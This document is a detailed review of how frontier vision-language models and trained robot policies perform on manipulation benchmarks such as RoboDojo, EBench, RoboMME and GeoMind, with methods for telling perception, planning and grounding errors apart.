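| Generalization | 12 | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Precision | 8 | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Long tasks | 8 | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Memory | 6 | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
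| Open-ended | 8 | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% |

The leaderboard gives each category equal weight, and GPT-6 Astra leads in only two of the five. Without the open-ended category, DM0.5 would lead GPT-6 Astra by 23.7% to 20.4%. Someone choosing a system for a particular job should therefore look at the category most similar to that job before the overall rank.

Individual tasks differ even more. These are some of the largest contrasts:

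| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place (push_T) | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Align blocks | 50% | 0% |
| Complete an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Build a tower (build_tower) | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 0% | 58.7% |
| Complete a set of mahjong tiles | 0% | 90% |

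The model does well on many tasks where the hard part is working out what to do, but that doesn't explain every result. It never completed the tic-tac-toe or mahjong tasks, even though tic-tac-toe has simple rules and the model picked the matching tile in one recorded mahjong attempt. Both tasks also require the gripper to place a piece, so knowing the right move isn't enough.

### Hints, examples and feedback

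The comparison with the trained policies isn't quite even. Besides the official instruction, the general-purpose models got a written description of each task and its scoring stages, taken from RoboDojo's documentation. Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the policies with this text. The description of the pickup task includes the requirement that the object rise at least 10 cm. In one successful attempt, the model wrote that it would lift the scissors "to more than 10 cm above their starting height", so it probably used the hint. A policy trained on demonstrations can learn the height from them instead. Nobody has measured how many points the hints added, but GPT-5.5 had them too, so they can't be the main reason for GPT-6 Astra's score.

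Giving the model a worked example didn't help in this test. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 340 scenes from 34 tasks, each time providing one successful attempt at the same task in a different layout. Success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example consisted of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was a written account. With the images and gripper positions, 31 failures became successes and 48 successes became failures, a difference that could be chance. With the written account, the counts were 18 and 52, which is very unlikely to be chance. The model may have copied positions that were wrong for the new layout, or the extra text itself may have hurt performance, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

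Demonstrations have helped in other studies, and the form of the example seems to matter. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on five difficult LIBERO-Plus tasks, with 50 attempts per condition. The model succeeded in 64% of attempts without an example, 46% when it saw only an example's first and last frames, and 78% with written steps. It reached 86% with written steps, video frames and recorded actions together, the only result clearly better than having no example.

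The model can also correct itself from the feedback after each movement. Zhang and colleagues took eight pickup scenes that it had already solved and disturbed its images or movements without telling it. It succeeded in all eight scenes with the images upside down, six with the images mirrored, four with the signs of all coordinates reversed, and three when each movement missed its target by about 10 cm in a random direction. In one attempt with reversed coordinates, it sent the gripper the wrong way, saw the near edge of the table in the wrist camera, and wrote that it had mixed up forward and back. The tool description listed the reversed limits, which may have given it a clue. Eight attempts per condition are too few to rank the disturbances, but replaying a memorised movement would be unlikely to work with random errors of 10 cm.

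Mistakes do more harm on real hardware. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots after the model repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. One of the 33 attempts they kept was a full success.

### Precision on other benchmarks

Results from EBench suggest that low precision is not specific to RoboDojo. EBench has 26 simulated tasks for a wheeled robot with two arms, and 510 test episodes. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the same colour images and robot measurements that the trained policies use. They also gave it one annotated demonstration per task, so the test was not zero-shot. The eight policies in the comparison had trained on 6,600 demonstrations.

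GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 46.7% of attempts, behind two world action models, OpenWAM-α at 55.3% and InternW0-Δ at 49.2%. Its success rate was 60.6% on tasks that need little precision, 40.2% on those that need a moderate amount, and 11.3% on four tasks with high-precision contact, where OpenWAM-α reached 32.5%. In every failed attempt to insert a peg or tighten a nut, GPT-6 Astra brought the part to the right place but failed at the final insertion or threading.

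The frontier models rarely had trouble finding the right object. In one task, the robot must pick out a thin bookmark on a cluttered desk and lay it on an open book. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts, while no trained policy exceeded 55%. It also coped better when the testers changed the objects, the background, the wording or all three. Its success rate stayed between 44% and 51% across these changes, while OpenWAM-α's varied by 17 percentage points.

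Trained policies can also fail at a simple new combination. Yao and colleagues asked the models to place a bookmark and then a pen on the same open book, although no training demonstration had shown a pen being placed on a book. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts, this time without a demonstration. OpenWAM-α and the VLA π0.5 failed all ten of theirs.

GPT-6 Astra did best on short tasks, at 73.2%, but scored only 27.3% on long ones. This may be partly because it moves the robot for so long between images. A typical command ran for 1.6 seconds before new images arrived, whereas π0.5 replanned once a second and InternW0-Δ three times a second. If a bottle tips over during a movement, the model can't respond until the movement ends, and then it has to use extra steps to pick the bottle up again. When the task was to move three detergent bottles, at least one tipped or fell in 19 of 20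 attempts.

Missing information causes some of the errors too. On four difficult LIBERO-Plus tasks, with 40 attempts per condition, Zhou and colleagues measured a success rate of 47.5% with colour images alone. Camera calibration, which links points in an image to directions in the workspace, raised it to 60.0%, and an exact depth map raised it to 67.5%. In three examples where the model had to estimate depth itself, its average error was between 2 and 4 cm. An error that size often doesn't matter for putting a toy in a basket, but it is far too large for putting a key in a lock.

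Touch made a bigger difference. On five contact tasks, with 100 attempts per condition, success rose from 14% with images alone to 50% when the model also received the measured forces as text. Adding pictures from the touch sensors raised it only to 30%. A low precision score from colour images is therefore partly due to the sensors, and a tester can find out how much by adding force readings. Half the attempts still failed with the forces, and better sensors won't fix a badly planned movement. Zhou and colleagues also built LIBERO-GeoMotion, a set of tasks that need exact alignment and movements that combine turning and shifting, on which the model's zero-shot success rate was only 11.1%.

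### What a high score on RoboMME means

RoboMME tests memory with 16 simulated tabletop tasks. The agent may have to recall which container hides a cube, count how often it has moved an object, or copy a movement from a video. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 800 scenes, and the model succeeded in 737, or 92.1%. The best previous entry on the leaderboard scored 60.8%. People scored 90.5%, but they chose skills from a menu, and a program with access to the simulator's true state carried them out, so their score isn't a fair benchmark for controlling the gripper.

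The model kept the whole attempt in its context, which is all the text and images it can draw on for its next answer. This included a camera frame for every 0.15 seconds of simulated time. A typical attempt took eight model calls and 148 images. Because the record is so short, the model only has to find the relevant moment later, without deciding in advance what to remember. The score is strong evidence that it can find that moment, but weak evidence that it could recall a block's position after hours of work, when keeping every frame would be impractical.

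The frame rate also affects results. In another version of the test, GPT-6 Astra received one frame every 1.5 seconds and chose skills for a program to carry out. At that rate, it could easily miss a short event, such as two containers changing places. When Jedlicki and colleagues supplied a frame every 0.15 seconds for five tasks that depend on such events, its successes rose from 159 to 239 out of 250. Those of GPT-4o, a much older model, rose only from 32 to 37. A tester who had seen only GPT-6 Astra's first result might have attributed its failures to poor memory when it had never received the information.

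Results on RoboDojo's six memory tasks are consistent with this. The model succeeded in 38.7% of attempts when Zhang and colleagues kept only the two latest sets of images, and in 56.7% when Zhou and colleagues let it look up any earlier observation. But they also gave it demonstrations and camera calibration, and ran only 60 attempts, so the longer history may not fully explain the difference.

RoboMME's physical demands seem fairly light for this model, and most of its failures don't seem to come from forgetting. Two tasks account for 46 of the 63 failures. In one of them, MoveCube, the robot must move a cube the way a video shows, by grasping it, pushing it with the gripper or pushing it with a stick. The model completed all 21 grasping scenes but only 6 of the 29 pushing scenes. In all 23 failures, it described the right method but declared the task finished with the gripper closed, although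 the benchmark requires it to be open at the end.

In StopCube, the robot has to press a button just as a moving cube reaches a target for, say, the second time. The model failed 23 times, 12 because it touched the button while getting into position and 11 because it pressed too late. Jedlicki and colleagues did not check whether it had counted the cube's passes correctly, so memory or perception errors could have contributed to these failures.

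The model succeeded in 92% of attempts at RoboMME's peg-insertion task and 20% at EBench's peg task. It had camera calibration on RoboMME but not on EBench, and the parts and motion software also differed. A task's name is therefore a poor guide to how much precision the task requires.

One sentence in the prompt raised the model's overall score by about six points. RoboMME's front camera faces the robot, and the instructions don't specify whose left they mean. In an earlier run, the model used the image's left and failed all 50 scenes of a task with left and right targets. Jedlicki and colleagues then added a sentence explaining the convention, and in the final run the model succeeded in 49 of the 50. Without those 49 successes, its overall score would have been 86.0%. The sentence only removes an ambiguity, but the researchers added it after seeing results on the test scenes, so the final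 score is less independent than one from a first run would be.

A tester could measure how much memory the tasks need by removing parts of the history. The model might get only the latest image, the old images without its notes, or its notes without the old images. Jedlicki and colleagues suggest these tests but have not run them. If the model scored nearly as well with only the latest image, the tasks would need less memory than their designers intended.

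### How newer models compare

In RoboColiseum, Huang and colleagues compared four general-purpose models from different companies, giving each the same tools, camera calibration and noisy depth readings. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and includes credit for completed sub-steps, so it is not a success rate. The table also lists three trained policies from the benchmark's leaderboard.

| Model | Overall | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation | Robustness |
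|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon (trained policy) | 0.775 | 0.896 | 0.679 | 0.661 | 0.865 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied (trained policy) | 0.769 | 0.891 | 0.744 | 0.644 | 0.798 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.763 | 0.966 | 0.825 | 0.467 | 0.793 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.760 | 0.994 | 0.783 | 0.459 | 0.804 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.709 | 0.955 | 0.777 | 0.400 | 0.704 |
| DM0.5 (trained policy) | 0.708 | 0.844 | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.734 |
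| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.669 | 0.859 | 0.694 | 0.388 | 0.734 |

More than one model can now control a robot. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored too closely to rank, since each model had only one attempt per scene. Gemini 4 Argon might have scored higher with more reasoning, but it ran at the medium setting because it responded too slowly at the high one.

All four general-purpose models do worst at general manipulation, which includes pouring, twisting and inserting, and they all trail the trained policies there. Huang and colleagues attribute most of these failures to poor judgement of how to handle an object. Such errors differ from missing a target by a few millimetres, and written advice on where to grip might fix some of them.

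The spatial track contains tasks similar to picking out the second block from the left. Opus 5.5 scored 1.00 both on choosing objects by absolute position and on choosing them by position relative to others, while GPT-6 Astra scored 0.92 and 0.93. But the track also includes stacking bowls, where all four models scored zero, mainly because they kept failing to grasp the rim until they ran out of steps. Without that task, Opus 5.5's spatial score would be 0.94 instead of 0.83, so a tester who used the lower score to measure spatial reasoning would be counting trouble with grasping against it.

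On RoboColiseum, the best general-purpose models perform about as well overall as the best trained policies. The comparison may already be out of date because it does not include the newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

The best trained policy in Cai and colleagues' comparison was behind GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo in September but ahead by October, with 29.6%. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra demonstrations and camera calibration and measured 26.9% over ten attempts per task, close to Cai and colleagues' 27.6%. Neither of these two results used the official number of attempts.

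### Pairing the model with a learned policy

General-purpose models are good at choosing the goal, and trained policies are often better at the movement, so several groups have combined them. On EBench, Yao and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra hand control to a policy for up to ten seconds at a time and then take it back. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), from the robotics company Galbot, describes a setup with closer supervision. On RoboDojo, the policy π0.5 proposes 50 steps of movement, and GPT-6 Astra either carries out up to 15 of them or replaces them with a short correction of its own.

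The table shows success rates. The policy is π0.5 except in the second row, and the Galbot Team ran the last three tests.

| Benchmark | Attempts per system | GPT-6 Astra alone | Policy alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBench | 510 | 46.7% | 41.4% | 53.0% |
| EBench, with InternW0-Δ | 510 | 46.7% | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| RoboDojo, ten tasks | 50 | 26% | 15.7% (from published scores) | 48% |
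| RoboCasa, 15 household tasks | 75 | 33.3% | 22.7% | 38.7% |
| RoboLab, ten tasks | 50 | 98% | 36% | 92% |

Pairing helps most when the policy has learned useful movements for the task. On RoboDojo, the π0.5 policy had been trained on the benchmark's tasks and supplied 86% of the steps. On a 100-point scale that gives partial credit, the score for tower building rose from 12 for GPT-6 Astra alone to 64 for the pair. The score for classifying objects fell from 100 to 71, so the policy could also hurt performance. RoboLab has no training data for its tasks, and the policy failed most of them, so GPT-6 Astra had little to gain from using it.

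The RoboCasa results fit this explanation. On combined tasks that were new to π0.5, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of 25 attempts alone and 9 of 25 with the policy. On single tasks that π0.5 had trained on, it succeeded in 7 alone and 13 with the policy. The overall gain, from 25 successes to 29, could easily be due to chance.

Pairing a frontier model with a robot policy especially helps robot hands with many joints. In a Galbot test with ten tasks, GPT-6 Astra alone averaged 16.6 out of 100 for partial progress, the policy π0.5 alone averaged 44.2, and the two together averaged 61.6. GPT-6 Astra's corrections made up only 12% of the steps, but they often came at important moments, such as after a missed grasp.

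Pairing the model with a policy can reduce token costs because the policy handles much of the movement. On EBench, Yao and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost $16.82 per success when it worked alone, $4.99 with π0.5 and $5.49 with InternW0-Δ. The Galbot Team's RoboDojo test used 625 million tokens with the policy and 1,132 million without it. On RoboCasa, however, the pair made more model requests than GPT-6 Astra alone, because reviewing a proposed movement also takes a request. None of these figures includes the cost of collecting demonstrations and training the policy.

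The overall gains also hide many losses. With π0.5, GPT-6 Astra solved 91 EBench episodes that it had failed alone, but failed 59 that it had solved alone. With InternW0-Δ, it gained 96 and lost 49. In a shop task, InternW0-Δ succeeded in 60% of attempts alone but in 5% when paired with GPT-6 Astra. A tester should therefore run the model, the policy and the pair on the same scenes, and count both the successes gained and those lost.

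Yao and colleagues traced many of the losses to the way the two share control. GPT-6 Astra handed the policy about two thirds of the steps, whether or not the policy was good at the task. The policy always followed the full task instruction, so it couldn't be assigned just the next part. When GPT-6 Astra took control back, it often moved one arm without making the other keep its grip, and the object fell. Using whichever of the two was better on each task would have given 56.2% with π0.5 and 60.8% with InternW0-Δ, more than either pair achieved. That choice requires knowing the results in advance, but the comparison shows how much poor coordination lowered the scores.

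Pairing GPT-6 Astra with a policy lowered success on EBench's four high-precision tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 17.5% of attempts alone and 7.5% when paired, and InternW0-Δ in 16.3% alone and 12.5% when paired. Choosing whichever of GPT-6 Astra and its partner did better on each task would have given only 21.3%, below OpenWAM-α's 32.5%. For work like inserting pegs, a better policy would probably help more than adding GPT-6 Astra to a weak one.

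## Telling errors of perception, planning and grounding apart

Before trying to improve the policy or the model, a tester needs to know which part of the agent causes most of the failures. The success rate doesn't show this, because different errors can end with the same wrong block in the gripper. The most direct test is to replace one part of the agent with ground truth, keep the rest fixed, and measure how much the success rate changes. Planning with a perfect simulator and training on the true state instead of pixels are both substitutions of this kind.

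### What a change in the score means

Suppose an agent gets perception right in 90% of its attempts at the block task, planning in 80% and execution in 50%. If the three are independent, the agent succeeds in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% of attempts. Perfect perception would raise this to 40%, perfect planning to 45% and perfect execution to 72%. Grounding would be a fourth factor in the product.

The gain from fixing one part depends on how well the others work. Perfect perception adds only 4 points here, from 36% to 40%, because most of the attempts it corrects then fail for another reason. If execution were already perfect, the same improvement would add 8 points, from 72% to 80%. In both cases, the original score divided by the new one is 0.9. When errors are independent, this ratio is the success rate of the part that the tester replaced.

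Small gains take many attempts to detect. A tester needs about 2,300 separate attempts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 36% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level, but fewer than 30 per condition for a rise from 36% to 72%. Running both conditions on the same scenes can reduce these numbers.

Real errors are often correlated. For example, a small, half-hidden block is hard to locate and to grasp. The three rates stay at 90%, 80% and 50% throughout the table, and the cases differ only in how the errors overlap and whether the agent can retry a movement.

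| Part made perfect | Independent errors | Errors overlap as much as possible | Errors never overlap | Independent errors, unlimited retries of the movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 50% | 20% | 72% |
| Perception | 40% | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| Planning | 45% | 50% | 40% | 90% |
| Execution | 72% | 80% | 70% | 72% |

When perception and execution errors overlap as much as possible, giving the agent perfect perception does not raise its success rate, because every attempt with a perception error also fails in execution. A tester who concluded from this that perception was fine would miss the perception errors in 10% of attempts.

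Retries change the diagnosis too. If the agent notices each failed grasp and can repeat it without doing damage, execution errors eventually disappear. The remaining failures come from mistakes that the agent repeats on every attempt, such as miscounting the row. With a single retry, the score would be 54%. The same agent can therefore fail mainly at execution under a short step budget and mainly at planning under a long one, so it makes sense to run the substitutions with the budget the agent will have in use.

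### A true description in place of the image

For an agent that accepts text, the tester can replace the image with a description such as "five blocks, at 10, 14, 20, 26 and 32 cm". If the agent then succeeds more often, misreading the image probably caused some of its failures. If it still fails to produce a workable plan, it also has a planning problem.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues, in *VSP*, applied this method to VLMs that solve puzzles from pictures. In the maze problems, the model must list the moves that take a player to a goal without falling into a hole. In the blocks problems, it must turn one arrangement of coloured stacks into another, moving only the top block of a stack each time. The benchmark also has four sub-tasks for each kind of problem:

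- Single object: say whether a given square has a hole, or what colour a given block is.
- Relation: say where the player is relative to the goal, or one block relative to another.
- Whole scene: choose the one of four text descriptions that matches the picture.
- Consequences: say whether a given series of moves is safe or possible.

The table shows accuracy for three models from 2024 and early 2025. The full-plan rows are averages over mazes from 3 × 3 to 8 × 8 squares and over blocks problems that need one to seven moves.

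| Task | Chance | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: single object | 50% | 58% | 66% | 72% |
| Maze: relation | 25% | 67% | 91% | 88% |
| Maze: whole scene | 25% | 58% | 96% | 97% |
| Maze: consequences | 50% | 74% | 80% | 79% |
| Maze: full plan | – | 38% | 56% | 43% |
| Blocks: single object | 17% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Blocks: relation | 25% | 90% | 96% | 84% |
| Blocks: whole scene | 25% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
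| Blocks: consequences | 50% | 76% | 76% | 94% |
| Blocks: full plan | – | 30% | 40% | 56% |

On the blocks problems, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 were about equally good at reading single blocks and whole scenes. Claude 3.7 was much better at predicting consequences and produced more correct plans, which suggests that they differed mostly in planning.

The maze results are harder to interpret. Both models almost always chose the right description of the whole maze, yet they often couldn't say whether a single square had a hole. Two of the three wrong descriptions give the wrong maze size, so a model can rule them out without looking at the holes. The single-square questions also use mazes in which about half the squares are holes, compared with about a fifth in the full task. So a tester can't multiply the sub-task scores to predict how often a model will solve the maze.

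A training experiment by Wu and colleagues gives another reason for caution. They trained LLaVA, a small open model, on 10,000 examples of each task separately. It solved 60% of the mazes but answered only 53% of the single-square questions correctly, hardly better than chance. A model that solves most mazes must be avoiding holes somehow. The single-square question may have been hard because the model had to find "row 3, column 3" before it could look for a hole there.

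The consequences task doesn't isolate planning either, because the model still has to read the picture. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the pictures with accurate text descriptions, and scores rose on every task, which is good evidence that perception limited these models. Perception wasn't the only limit, though. *VSP* (2024), the first version of the study, found that Gemini 1.0 still did poorly on the reasoning tasks when given the text.

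A description can also help in ways unrelated to perception. A list in left-to-right order makes "the second from the left" easy to find, so the list should be in random order, with coordinates. Many models also handle text better than pictures. To control for this, the tester can have the agent describe the image, then plan from that description alone in a new session. The tester can then compare the result with that from a true description in the same format, since the two descriptions differ mainly in accuracy. On a robot, the description also needs updating after every movement to stay true.

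### A supplied plan

To test planning, the tester gives the agent the correct order of steps and lets it carry them out. For the block task with no room for the fingers, the plan might be "slide the first block aside, then grasp the second from the left and put it behind the cup". If the agent succeeds more often with the plan, it probably had trouble finding this order on its own. If its success rate stays the same, it may already have been planning well, or it may fail at a later stage even with a correct plan.

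The wording of a supplied plan can affect which of the agent's abilities it replaces. "Move to 14 cm and close the gripper" gives the position of the block as well as the plan, so it replaces perception and grounding too. The expert subgoal pictures that helped the V-JEPA 2.1 planner have the same drawback, because each picture shows where the gripper and objects should be.

When no correct plan is available, a tester can change the planner and keep the rest of the system the same. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated household tasks in which the robot must reach or place an object according to its direction, distance or size. Five models each wrote programs to control the robot, using the same perception tools and motion commands. Qwen3.5-4B completed the fewest tasks, at 5.1%, and Claude Fable 5.1 completed the most, at 51.4%.

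The shared tools were therefore good enough for at least half the tasks, and the weaker programs made poor use of them. But each program also decided what to ask the perception tools and when to try again, so planning alone doesn't explain the differences between programs. The two Qwen models committed to a wrong object in only 7% to 9% of attempts, but 83% to 87% of their attempts ended without committing to any object, so the low rate of wrong choices doesn't mean that they understood the instructions well.

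### A marked target in GeoMind

A tester can test grounding by marking the right object in the image. *GEOMIND* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulated tabletop benchmark with six families of tasks, many of them with identical or nearly identical objects. The tasks require little dexterity. In many of them, the agent only has to hold the gripper within 6 cm of the right cube for a second. In the placement tasks, it starts with the cube in its gripper.

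The table gives an example from each family, along with the best score among six VLAs and the score of the oracle.

| Family | Example | Best VLA | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target identification | Go to the second cube from the left | 42.5% (InternVLA-M1) | 100% |
| Relational grounding | Put the cube inside the blue box | 50.0% (InternVLA-M1) | 98% |
| Constraint composition | Go to the red cube closest to the blue plate that isn't the leftmost cube | 50.0% (Spatial-Forcing) | 100% |
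| Geometric inference | Place the cube midway between two others | 27.5% (π0.5) | 100% |
| Scene updating | Go to the cube that is leftmost after a reordering | 45.8% (SpatialVLA) | 98% |
| Identity tracking | Go to the cube that started in the middle | 37.5% (OpenVLA and Spatial-Forcing) | 100% |

Across all 20 basic task variants, with 48 attempts at each, InternVLA-M1 scored highest at 26.4%, followed by Spatial-Forcing at 24.0%. Both have extra components or training for spatial tasks. The oracle scored 99.3%.

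The oracle's score shows that the tasks are possible, but this 73-point gap alone can't show whether the VLAs failed because of grounding. The oracle gets the true target from the simulator, but it also uses a scripted controller to move the arm. The VLAs had to produce the movements themselves, without any fine-tuning on the benchmark's robot, cameras or tasks. Two of them, π0 and π0.5, also ran with rotation switched off and the gripper fixed. Both scored zero on relational grounding, where one task requires the robot to release a cube on top of a block, so the fixed gripper may explain part of that result.

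The marked-target test is more informative. Wang and colleagues gave π0.5 the target's name and a visual cue, and kept the policy, scenes, commands and success rule the same. Its success rate rose from 11.3% to 39.2%. (π0.5 scored 12.5% in the main test, so the starting figure probably comes from a separate run.)

GeoMind also includes agents in which a VLM finds the target and a scripted routine moves the arm, which allows a comparison of both sources of difficulty.

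| Source of the target | A VLA moves the arm | A script moves the arm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 11.3% (π0.5) | 4.0% to 16.9% (VLM-based agents) |
| The simulator | 39.2% (π0.5 with the cue) | 99.3% (oracle) |

Finding the target and moving the arm both seem to be serious problems. If the errors were independent, π0.5 would have chosen the right target about 29% of the time (11.3 ÷ 39.2) and completed the movement in 39% of the attempts where it had the right target. These are rough estimates, because the cue may also have helped or hindered the policy in other ways. The VLM-based agents' low scores are weak evidence about current models, because those agents used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are much older than the models that now choose objects by position almost perfectly on RoboColiseum.

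A mark on the right object shows the agent both where the object is and which one the instruction refers to, so it replaces both perception and grounding. To separate the two, a tester can first outline all five blocks identically, which shows the agent where the blocks are but leaves it to choose one, and then outline only the second block. The tester can also mark a wrong block in a few attempts, because an agent that goes there must be following the mark.

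Changing the instructions gave further evidence of a grounding problem. Wang and colleagues made the instructions or the choice of objects harder to interpret in seven task variants, while keeping the spatial goals the same. All six VLAs did worse, and their average score fell from 22.6% to 14.2%. Changes to the appearance of the scene had less consistent effects, and two of the VLAs scored the same.

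Measuring the gripper's distance from the target is a weaker way to find grounding errors. Wang and colleagues recorded the average distance during each attempt and the final distance from the goal. A large distance can mean the agent chose the wrong block, moved badly towards the right one, or started far away. Comparing the gripper's distances to all the candidate blocks is better. If the target was the second block but the gripper came much closer to the third, the agent was probably heading for the wrong one.

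### When the policy has learned to use the mark

Chen and colleagues use such a comparison in BEHAVIOR-Spatial. An attempt is a strict success if the robot completes the task. Soft successes also include incomplete attempts that show signs that the robot chose the right target. In reaching tasks, the sign is that the gripper came closer to the right object than to any other.

One version of a vision-language-action model (VLA) trained on ordinary images, while another also received an extra image in which a dot marked the true target. The first test used new scenes and instructions. The second reused scenes from training but changed the target named in the instruction.

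| Test | Version | Soft success | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes | No dot | 41.6% | 27.9% |
| New scenes | True dot | 60.3% | 44.8% |
| Changed instruction | No dot | 16.1% | 10.0% |
| Changed instruction | True dot | 38.0% | 24.9% |

The dot helped in both tests, but this comparison is between two policies that were trained differently, so it doesn't isolate the dot's effect. A cleaner test kept the policy that had learned to use dots and changed only what placed them. When Qwen3.5-4B placed the dots instead of the simulator, soft success in new scenes fell from 60.3% to 48.8%. The 11.5-point drop measures how much that model's pointing errors reduced success.

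Giving a policy true dots doesn't ensure that it uses them. With changed instructions, the version without dots committed to a wrong target in 70.0% of attempts, and the version with true dots still did so in 43.9%. Many of these policies' movements apparently came from associating a familiar scene with the action they had learned for it.

In one task, the robot had to reach for one of two paperback books. Chen and colleagues varied how the robot approached the books in the training demonstrations. After this, wrong choices under changed instructions fell from 79.7% to 43.5% and soft success rose from 11.6% to 36.2%. Strict success stayed at 10.1% because, as in the worked example with overlapping errors, the attempts that no longer ended in a wrong choice fell short for other reasons.

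The gap between soft and strict success can help a tester decide what to replace first. When the robot had to place a carving knife, soft success was 70.8% but strict success was 29.2%, so it makes sense to replace execution first. When it had to put a bowl in a cabinet, both rates were 15.0% and it chose the wrong place 77.5% of the time, so marking the target would be more useful.

### Answering questions and completing tasks

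Testers sometimes use picture questions as an easier substitute for a robot test. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. Its Embodied Agent Arena has 1,000 cases from 32 existing sources and a new set called GeoProbe. Ten models answered questions about space, carried out household and science procedures through ready-made operations, and controlled simulated robots.

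| Model | Spatial questions | Planning tasks | Robot manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 68.9% | 36.9% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.4% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 63.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 60.7% | 44.6% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 51.6% | 31.2% | 20.9% |
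| Qwen 3.5 397B | 50.6% | 19.1% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 48.0% | 19.1% | 11.0% |

Models that answered more spatial questions correctly generally completed more planning tasks too (rank correlation about 0.82). But GPT-6 Astra completed more than twice as many planning tasks as Qwen 3.8 Max, even though the two answered spatial questions almost equally well.

The questions and the tasks use different scenes, so this contrast isn't a substitution test. In 94 of the 157 planning tasks, the models work from text or symbols instead of images. GPT-6 Astra solved 84 of those 94. Qwen 3.8 Max solved at most 58 of them, since it solved 58 planning tasks in total. So perception can't explain the whole gap between the two models.

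Some failures come from faulty code rather than from perception, planning or grounding. On CALVIN, a robot benchmark in which each attempt has five consecutive goals, Qwen 3.8 Max produced code that failed to run in 103 of 200 rounds, mostly because of syntax errors. Fixing the code was rarely enough, however. Across all ten models, 65 attempts contained a code error. Later code ran without an error in 62 of them, but only three of those went on to complete the task.

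BEHAVIOR-Spatial shows a smaller mismatch between answering and acting. GPT-6 Astra answered 82.1% of the benchmark's single-image questions correctly and Claude Fable 5.1 answered 70.5%, but Fable 5.1's programs completed slightly more robot tasks (51.4%, compared with 47.3% for Astra's). Both models' programs relied on the same perception tools, so the models' own ability to read images probably mattered less in the robot tasks.

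### The right region but an unusable point

Even when a model finds the right object, it may choose a point in the image where the robot can't act. Huang and colleagues asked the models to draw a box around the part of an object that the robot should use and to name one point for contact. They scored the box by dividing the area it shared with the correct region by the total area the two covered.

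In one case, Gemini 4 Argon had to find where to grasp a pair of scissors. Its box was good, with an overlap of 0.784, but its point missed the part to grasp. This happened in four of five runs. Of 350 answers, 16 had an acceptable box but an unusable point, and in all 16 the point lay inside the model's own box. A box around an irregular object also contains empty space, so a robot that aimed for a point there could close its gripper on nothing.

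Qwen 3.5 397B often made the opposite error. It gave a valid point with a poor box 96 times and got both right only 18 times. A valid point might be enough for a simple grasp, but for wiping or pouring the robot may also need to know how far the usable surface extends. A tester should therefore score whichever output the robot will use.

A step in a plan can also refer to the wrong part of an object. In a household task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned a bar of soap and put it in "Bathtub", but the simulator required "BathtubBasin", the part that holds the water. The model met only one of the three goal conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash first made the same mistake, then moved the soap to the basin and completed the task. Both models had the steps in the right order, so a supplied plan would have helped only if it had named the basin.

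A model can locate a point correctly in the image and still get its depth wrong. In 56 scenes, the models had to draw the path an object should take. GPT-6 Astra placed both ends of the path correctly in the image in 35 scenes, but in 21 of those 35, the path failed a condition on where it had to start or end in three dimensions. Marking the target in the image might not have fixed these failures, because a two-dimensional mark doesn't show how far away the target is.

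GeoProbe separates depth errors in overall scale from errors in relative distance by rescaling a model's estimates. Its 168 questions, mostly about computer-generated scenes, test estimates of camera position, motion, depth and size. For depth, Huang and colleagues first measured the average error as a fraction of the true distance. They then multiplied all of a model's estimates for a scene by the single factor that brought them closest to the true distances. If a model puts blocks at 35, 42 and 56 cm when they are at 50, 60 and 80 cm, this correction removes the entire error.

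| Model | Original depth error | Error after correcting the scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29.9% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 31.2% | 20.3% |

Gemini 4 Argon and Qwen 3.5 397B started with almost the same error, but most of Gemini's came from getting the overall scale wrong. An object of known size in the scene might therefore help Gemini a great deal, but it would help Qwen much less because Qwen also misjudged the distances relative to one another.

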